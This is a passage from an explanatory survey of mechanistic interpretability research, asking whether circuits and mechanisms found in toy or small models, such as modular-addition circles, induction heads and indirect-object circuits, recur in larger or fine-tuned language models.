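Some models are made from other models. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so the new model starts with all of that model's weights and then changes some of them. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. A student that starts from random weights learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights, so distillation gives less reason than fine-tuning to expect a shared mechanism. It can still make models similar. Google trained both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by distillation, which may be part of why maps between them work.

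Descent by fine-tuning matters for frontier models because every chatbot starts as a base model that only predicted text. A developer who finds a circuit in the base model might expect to find it in the chatbot too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this expectation on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on a task while trying to preserve its performance on another, and repeatedly extracted the task's circuit during training. They measured how much the circuit had changed by adding up the changes in every connection's causal effect.

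Fine-tuning changed the circuits considerably, even for tasks the models could already do. The models chose the right gendered pronoun more than 85% of the time before fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning still replaced many of the components important for that task. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. The team interprets this to mean that skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, are more likely than stored facts to move to different components. Some of the difference between attention and MLPs may be noise, since attention circuits also varied more when the team extracted circuits twice from the same model using different examples.

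The team then tested whether knowing the original circuit helped with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned only the 800 components that seemed most important for arithmetic in Mistral-7B. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts worked about as well, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer parameters. A larger circuit did beat random choice, perhaps because it included more of the parts that would become important later.

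The original circuit did slightly better than random choice at making a model forget facts about biology, with a forgetting score of 0.736 against 0.716. The team thinks earlier successes with this approach came from tasks like this one, where the circuit moves less. A gap of 0.02 is weak evidence for that explanation.

Choosing components from the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning gave a clear advantage on arithmetic. But the team first had to fine-tune the whole model to find that circuit, so they could not identify the components they needed even from its direct ancestor, the model before fine-tuning.

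## How have mechanisms worked out in toy models fared in language models?

Toy models have even less in common with frontier models than the networks compared so far do. But researchers have looked in language models for three mechanisms worked out in toy models: a way of adding numbers, a proposed way of learning from examples in a prompt, and superposition.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, showing it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. It learned to answer nearly all of the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy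 grokking.

The trained network turns each number into a point on a circle. With modulus p, the number a becomes the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where the whole number k sets how far round the circle each step of one goes. The network then combines the points for a and b using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines, which gives the point for a + b. Finally, it compares that point with the point for every possible answer c. Leaving out the weight on each term, the score for c is

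score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which wraps around to 2.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 1, 2 and 3 together | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

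With a single value of k, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score fairly close to it. Adding more values of k widens the gap, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer. The extra values matter more when the modulus is larger. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

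The evidence for this explanation is unusually good. A formula with five fitted weights, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing those five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### Two algorithms for one task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks sometimes solve the same task differently. They call the method above the Clock. In the other method, the Pizza, the network averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, halfway between them in angle, so doubling its angle gives the sum. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas the Pizza needs only something like an absolute value, which is easier for an MLP to compute.

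Averaging has a cost, because the average of two points on opposite sides of a circle is close to the centre and has hardly any direction. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score, which for a single k is

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7 and k = 1, the Pizza gives the correct answer to 5 + 4 a score of 0.90. The correct answer to 6 + 3 is the same number but scores only 0.22, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The Clock gives both a score of 1. Networks that use the Pizza make up for this weakness by running several copies on different circles. In one network, a single circle got 33% of the answers right and three circles together got 91%.

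Zhong and colleagues used this difference in scores to tell the algorithms apart. They studied a network whose attention heads had to treat all tokens equally, and isolated one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%.

They then trained many one-layer networks, varying the width and the strength of attention. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks tended to learn the Pizza. At some strengths of attention, widening the network was enough to change the algorithm it learned. This makes it harder to extrapolate to a larger model, since the task, the data and the rest of the design were the same.

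Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the shares for two, three and four layers were 10%, 12% and 6%. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have used slightly distorted circles. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work. Nanda and colleagues had reported broadly consistent results in deeper networks, so the two papers give different impressions of how common the Clock is.

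McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles a classical way to find a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is in both lists. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, though it favours a group of them rather than ruling out the rest. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

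Whether modular addition supports the universality hypothesis therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe the mechanism, as it did with the genes and pathways of the vertebrate segmentation clock. A more general description covers more networks but is less useful for intervening in any one of them. For example, someone who wanted to disable the calculation would still have to find out whether attention or the MLP does the crucial step.

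The circles do turn up in quite different toy systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to produce a picture of the answer.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models mostly need ordinary addition, where 36 + 59 is 95 and the sum doesn't wrap around. Circles are still useful because the last digit repeats every ten numbers. On a circle with a period of 10, 36 sits six tenths of the way round and 59 sits nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95.

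In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for such circles in three models with about six to eight billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number fitted what they call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. These periods suit the decimal system, whereas the toy networks had used apparently arbitrary frequencies.

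To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the two researchers ran it on a sum and replaced the activations for the first number with those for another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 8.34 points. Using a helix fitted to those activations instead raised it by 7.21, so the helix keeps most of the information needed for the sum, even though it describes each number with only nine values. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09.

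Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm, but the researchers could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identity there. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that step, so finding a circle for the answer doesn't establish which of them the model uses, if either.

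Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some of the possible answers. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for instance, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On "226 − 68 =" it raises the score of every number in that range, including the correct 158. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and the correct answer gets the highest score because more of the rules favour it.

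About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for Llama3-8B to do most of its arithmetic, and researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers, so the 91% depends on how much overlap was required and on which rules the researchers thought of.

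The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads a circle of period 10 will respond to all sums ending in the same digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a rule. A neuron that reads the straight part of the helix could respond to a range of values. The papers may well describe many of the same neurons, with one focusing on how the model represents numbers and the other on how it selects an answer. They mainly disagree about whether the parts form a single algorithm. The models' mistakes are a reason for caution on this point, since GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, while the toy networks were nearly perfect.

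The arithmetic also developed differently during training. The toy model memorised its sums and then switched to a general method. Nikankin and colleagues examined snapshots from part of Pythia-6.9B's training and found that its rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. The second path includes a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table: it is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. Only 95 fits both the rough size and the last digit. The researchers traced these paths in a more readable substitute for parts of the model, then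 checked them by intervening on Haiku itself.

Combining a rough size with an exact last digit resembles the intersection of clues that McCracken and colleagues describe. But looking up the last digit in a table differs from multiplying sines and cosines, even if both start from a representation that repeats every ten.

Researchers who knew about the periodic representations of numbers in toy networks had good reason to look for them in language models, and they found them in several. Nobody has shown that the whole modular addition algorithm carried over. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that models of other sizes may use other methods, and that a model which splits numbers into single digits must do something extra to combine them. The helix may also be only part of how these models represent numbers, since it did worse than a generic statistical summary on three of the five other tasks they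 tried, including integer division.

### Learning from a prompt as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, such as film reviews labelled as positive or negative. This in-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the model still does something equivalent to training by gradient descent as it reads the prompt. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

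In the simplest version, the examples are N pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i), and the task is to find a weight w such that y = wx. The error is the sum of (wx_i − y_i)² over the examples, divided by 2N. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i

so the prediction for a new input x_q is

w x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

An attention head can compute exactly this sum if x_q is the query, each x_i is a key, each y_i is a value, and the head scales its total by η/N.

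For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and the learning rate η is 0.4. The prediction is (0.4/2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct because the pairs follow y = 2x. But the learning rate has to suit the inputs. If the pairs were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also follow y = 2x, the same head would predict 24 instead of 6.

After showing that such a head could exist, von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on randomly generated problems of this kind, with ten-dimensional inputs. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the training range, and their weights matched the construction apart from trivial rescaling. The researchers suggest that in-context learning in language models arises in a similar way, but caution that their result probably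 explains only a limited part of a complex process.

The toy model differs from a pretrained language model in several ways, and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises most of them as objections.

| In the toy model | In a pretrained language model |
|---|---|
| Attention uses the raw match between query and key. | A step called softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. |
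| One token holds both an example's input and its answer. | The input and the answer are separate tokens. |
| All the training data are problems of the type in the test. | The training data are ordinary text. |
| The factor η/N is built into the weights, so it suits one number of examples. | The same weights handle any number of examples, including none. |
| At the width of the language model LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the query and key weights would be zero. | Far fewer weights are close to zero. |
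| The order of the examples makes no difference. | The order can change the answer considerably. |

Some of these differences matter less than others. Von Oswald and colleagues found that when the input and the answer arrive as separate tokens, the early part of a trained transformer can merge them first. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) restored the softmax and replaced the regression task with classification. They showed that attention can then carry out a variant of gradient descent whose step size adapts to the prompt, and that trained one-layer models behaved much like it. However, these models still had a single attention head, received each input and its answer as one token, and were trained only on the task.

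Shen and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, to test whether learning from examples in a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent. They gave the model up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, and recorded the words it ranked as the most likely answers. They then fine-tuned it on the same examples with gradient descent and tested it again without the examples in the prompt. If the two processes were equivalent, the predictions should have matched, but the ten most likely words overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. The model also learned much more slowly through fine-tuning, reaching only 42% accuracy with eight news examples and 69% with 512.

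The order of the examples is another problem for the theory. Gradient descent on the whole set averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter. Order does matter for methods that update after each example, but Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning is considerably more sensitive to it than even those methods are.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues is better evidence against a simple equivalence than against the original proposal. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed gradient descent on a small model implicit in the activations, whereas Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or one of its value matrices. They could not search every part of the network for the implicit model, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Some of the evidence for it is also weak. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that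 similarity scores between in-context learning and gradient descent were about as high for untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt.

Results from other toy models also count against the theory. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers with ordinary softmax attention on straight-line functions. Many were almost perfect on problems like those in training, but every model's predictions stayed within certain limits, however large the correct answer was.

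In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) measured how quickly such a model fails. They trained it on functions with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened that range in the tests without changing the inputs. The average squared error was 0.000009 on the original range, 0.04 when the range was twice as wide and 27 when it was ten times as wide. If the model were doing gradient descent, the error on the widest range should have been only about 0.0009, because multiplying every y by ten in the formula above multiplies the prediction by ten and the squared error by 100.

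Part of the cause is a rescaling step just before the output, which limits how large a prediction can be. But a model trained without that step also failed on wider ranges, and attention tended to concentrate on only a few of the examples. The limit on output size may matter less for a language model, which writes a large number as a series of tokens instead of producing it as one value.

The existence claim has therefore held up. A transformer can learn from its prompt by gradient descent, and training can lead it to do so. Shen and colleagues stress the gap between this and the presence claim, which is that models trained on ordinary text do the same. Nobody has established the presence claim. Any transformer that learns in context plausibly does so partly by comparing the new input with earlier examples and weighting their answers by how similar they are, but many methods besides gradient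 descent would also do this.

### Superposition from three features to millions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) asked when a network would store more features than it has dimensions. The toy network receives a list of feature values x, most of them zero, squeezes it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and then tries to recover the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

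The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant for each feature.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. If b is zero and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers the list perfectly. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers both at only half their true values. Sharing therefore works well when features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of cases, compared with 50% if each is active half the time.

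When features were often active, the trained networks represented only as many features as they had dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, for example five in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon.

If language models do the same, researchers should be able to separate their activations into many more features than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to do this. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used one to separate the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. Applying the technique to a commercial model tested whether it would still work, because large models, as Anthropic acknowledged, behave differently from small ones.

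Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked in large language models, up to a point. In 2024 Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for flattery, deception and errors in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. The same year, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

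Neither dictionary was complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list the boroughs of London, but the largest of its SAEs, with 34 million features, had one for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a large sample of text. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its own SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's performance fell to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The model evidently uses the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out, even though that part is small by some measures.

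SAEs have also disappointed as tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, particularly requests unlike those in the training data. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs with probes on 113 classification tasks and found that they had no consistent advantage.

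The toy model could not have revealed these problems because its designers chose the features. They knew how many there were and could check whether the network had recovered each one, but nobody has a list of the features in Claude or GPT-4. They also made every feature a single value, which the network could store along a single direction. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in real models doesn't fit this pattern, because a number's position on a circle takes at least two dimensions to describe. An SAE that represents each feature with a single direction may split such a circle into separate features, such as one for numbers ending in 6.

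Readable features are limited evidence that a model uses superposition the way the toy model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also produced features that scored well on automated tests of interpretability. Interventions like the one on the Golden Gate Bridge feature are better evidence.

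Part of this toy model again carried over to language models, whose activations contain many more readable directions than dimensions. There is much less evidence that language models arrange features in triangles and pentagons, and superposition itself remains a hypothesis there. Researchers also haven't obtained the complete inventory of features they hoped for. This matters for safety because a developer who searches the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found in a frontier model, and sees none for deception active, can't conclude that the model is honest. The SAE may have missed the relevant feature.

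## Which circuits of small language models recur in larger ones?

Comparing a small language model with a larger one isolates the effect of size better than comparing a toy model with a larger one. But researchers first have to decide what counts as the same circuit in both models, because an attention head's number in one model doesn't identify the matching head in another.

### Five ways in which circuits can match

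Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", drawing on the ways neuroscientists compare brains. The examples in the table are about heads that attend to the previous token.

| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token. |
| Developmental | The point in training when the components appear | The heads appear after about two billion tokens. |
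| Positional | The components' place in the network | The heads are in layer 3, or about halfway up. |
| Relational | The components' connections to others | The heads supply information to a particular kind of head in a later layer. |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights. |

Trott thinks only the functional match is necessary. A match on the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits are alike, and each axis supports different predictions. For instance, someone who wants to disable a circuit by removing an earlier component needs the relational match.

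To try out the scheme, Trott measured attention to the previous token in Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. A head that gives the previous token 90%, 60% and 90% of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

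In all four sizes, the highest score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in that score across all the models. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, and positions differed even more between sizes.

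Trott also found that the growth curves of different-sized models had an average correlation of 0.95. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so this shows little more than similar timing. The models also shared their training data and saw the same number of tokens at each step, so a model trained differently might not share that timing. As Trott points out, the study measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on them.

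### Induction heads

Heads that attend to the previous token form the best-known circuit in language models together with induction heads, which sit in later layers. Suppose a model is given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the position of "sat", a previous-token head stores the information that the token before it was "cat". At the second "cat", an induction head's query matches positions that follow a "cat", so the head attends to "sat" and makes the model more likely to output "sat" next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

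In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are behind most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which covers more than learning a task from examples. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period.

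In small models, the team could test whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. An ordinary one-layer model can't form these heads, because their two steps need two layers. When the team changed the attention keys so that each could include information about the previous token, one-layer models gained in-context learning too. The team also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Removing these heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but the team considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were its main cause.

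Olsson and colleagues did no such removals in their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. There they relied mainly on the shared timing, which they measured at only about 15 points in training. They also found a few heads in a large model that met the definition of an induction head and did more abstract work, such as matching words across English, French and German. In their own table, they rate the inference from small models to large ones as "Analogy". They argue that if the mechanism changed with size, some measurement should show where, and none did. But they also note that larger models have more heads and could form other mechanisms during the same period.

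*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) removed induction heads from models of up to seven billion parameters and measured how well the models still completed repeated random sequences. Removing six heads did 80% of the possible damage in Qwen2.5-7B, while the same share in Pythia-6.9B took 28. This is good evidence that induction heads do the copying in these models. However, the test covers only copying, and researchers still disagree about the heads' role in learning from examples.

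Induction heads can also do the same thing in different ways. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version that doesn't use a previous-token head. Instead, a head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then attends to the position after it. Removing previous-token heads might therefore stop the copying in one model but not in another that uses this version.

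### The indirect-object circuit in Pythia

GPT-2 small's circuit for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is a harder case because it has more parts. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this circuit in Pythia models throughout their training. They also studied three other tasks:

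- continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- following "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he"
- following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"

To find a circuit, the team treated each model as a network of connected heads and MLPs. They paired every sentence with a corrupted version that had a different correct answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. Testing every connection separately would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much performance would drop if each one carried activations from the corrupted sentence. They then kept the connections with the largest estimated drops, corrupted all the others, and searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

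The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but the team extracted circuits only from those with up to 2.8 billion. They measured only behaviour in the two largest models because finding circuits would have taken too much computation. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the indirect-object task, so the comparison of the circuit for that task covers models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The largest of these is a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3.

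Within this range, Tigges and colleagues found the same main kinds of head. At each step of the circuit, they measured what share of the heads' total effect came from heads of the expected kind. If all the heads at one step shifted the preference for "Mary" by 10 units, and heads of the expected kind contributed 7 of them, the share would be 70%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and were fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They would have fallen if an unfamiliar kind of head had taken over. But the calculation includes only heads, so MLPs could have taken over part of the heads' role in a larger model without lowering the shares.

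Even within one model, the roles of individual heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. On another task, a head in layer 11 took over as one in layer 5 faded. Performance stayed stable through these changes, just as the simulated plants kept their pattern while evolution replaced the links that produced it. A finding about a specific head may therefore not hold even for a later snapshot of the same model.

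Larger models also tended to use larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks, though it was calculated from only a few model sizes. The team found that additional heads often took on the same roles instead of more specialised ones. Removing two or three name movers might therefore disable the circuit in a small model but have little effect in a large one.

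One type of component has opposite effects in two model families. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared in the text. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name, which hurts performance on this task. In Pythia they help, because they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which appears twice. An engineer who relied on the GPT-2 finding would therefore get the direction of the effect in Pythia wrong, even though biologists expect an effect's direction to carry over more reliably than its size.

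### Tasks that small models can already do

Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because small models can do them. All but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end of training, so a better method would have done little to improve a larger model's performance. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, might give different results. They also acknowledge that they studied only one family of models, Pythia, so they can't tell whether the results depend on its design and training. The yeast experiments had a similar limit, since they could test a human gene only on a function that yeast also needs.

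The result is still informative despite this choice of tasks, because the larger models could have used another method and, as far as the measurements show, did not. It supports the claim that models of the same family probably use similar kinds of components when they do a simple task equally well. It gives much less reason to expect similar components when the larger model does the task better.

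Larger models are better at telling apart the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared how far apart a model places two uses of a word with how related people judge them to be. The distances accounted for 15% of the variation in human ratings at 14 million parameters, 52% at 410 million and 60% at 6.9 billion.

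In the two smaller models, the researchers found heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. These heads might have passed for the same mechanism on the original sentences, but they differed when the researchers put "kind of" between the two words or used sentences in which a verb settled the meaning. Most of the candidate heads in the 14-million-parameter model worked poorly on the changed sentences, whereas several in the 410-million-parameter model worked well, so the larger model's heads seemed to do a more general job. Removing the heads made disambiguation worse, particularly in the smaller model, which depended on them more.

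### Different families, same task

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the kinds of attention head in the indirect-object circuit matter equally in models from different developers. The three models studied each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE was trained on similar data to OLMo but selects 8 of 64 expert blocks for each token. Xu identified heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with average values, and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows this change in percentage points. Brackets show the average change over ten random draws of heads from the same layers, where Xu reports it.

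| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |

A different kind of head had the largest harmful effect in each model. On this evidence, the finding that previous-token heads are essential in Pythia 1B does not hold in the other two models, even though all three are about the same size.

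The models may be more alike than the table suggests. Accuracy here means that the correct name is the most likely next word, and OLMoE often ranked some other word above both names. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, S-inhibition heads mattered in all three models. Removing one group of heads at a time also hid part of the name movers' role in Pythia. Removing the name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and put the wrong name ahead of the correct one.

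The two studies of Pythia also define "name mover" differently. Tigges and colleagues required such a head to copy names and to affect the answer. Xu required only that it attend to the right name, so some of Xu's name movers may not copy names. The results are strong evidence against assuming that the main cause is the same in every model, but they don't show that the models share no algorithm.

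Results for number comparison are similar. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters with questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% correctly. The team ran each model on a question whose answer was no, replaced one attention head's output with the output that head produced when the numbers were swapped, and measured how far the answer moved towards yes.

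In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 moved the answer 37% and 20% of the way, while no other head moved it more than about 7%. The team could separate the questions by their answer in the activations leaving that layer, but not in those entering it. This suggests that the two heads make the comparison instead of passing on a result. The other Qwen models also had one or two leading heads in a later layer. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the answer was already visible some layers before the strongest head, and the team concluded that these models spread the comparison over many components.

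The contrast between families is less clear in the team's own scores. The strongest head in Llama-3-8B moved the answer by 23% and the next by 9%, so the effect was more concentrated than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two heads moved it by 22% and 13%. The claim that Llama works differently therefore depends mostly on where the answer becomes visible. Bhardia and colleagues judged this by plotting the two directions in which the activations varied most, so they would have missed information along other directions. They have good evidence that the circuit is fairly consistent within the Qwen family, and weaker evidence about how the other models do the task. Equal accuracy did not guarantee the same layout of heads. Attention design may explain some of these differences, as Venkatesh argues, but the families also differ in their data and training.

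### How much circuits vary within one model

Researchers need to know how much circuits differ within a single model before they attribute a difference between two circuits to the models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports separate indirect-object circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for different sentence forms. A circuit found on sentences that name the recipient first scored 0.87 on such sentences, but only 0.54 on sentences that name the giver first. The circuit found on giver-first sentences scored at least 0.93 on both kinds. With an older search method, the recipient-first circuit's score fell much less, from 0.96 to 0.86, so part of the difference came from the search method.

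Circuits with different parts can also work alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this for circuits extracted from different inputs, on a copying task and then on subject–verb agreement. The agreement circuits kept on average about 90–94% of the models' accuracy, and removing their connections left less than 1%. Low overlap between the circuits of a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms.

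High overlap can mislead too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlapped even when the tasks were as unrelated as addition and school science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task. Some heads and MLPs probably help with almost every task, so finding them in two circuits is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. A better test of whether a circuit recurs in a larger model would compare what matching parts do across many inputs and include an unrelated task as a control.

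### A circuit with no counterpart in smaller models

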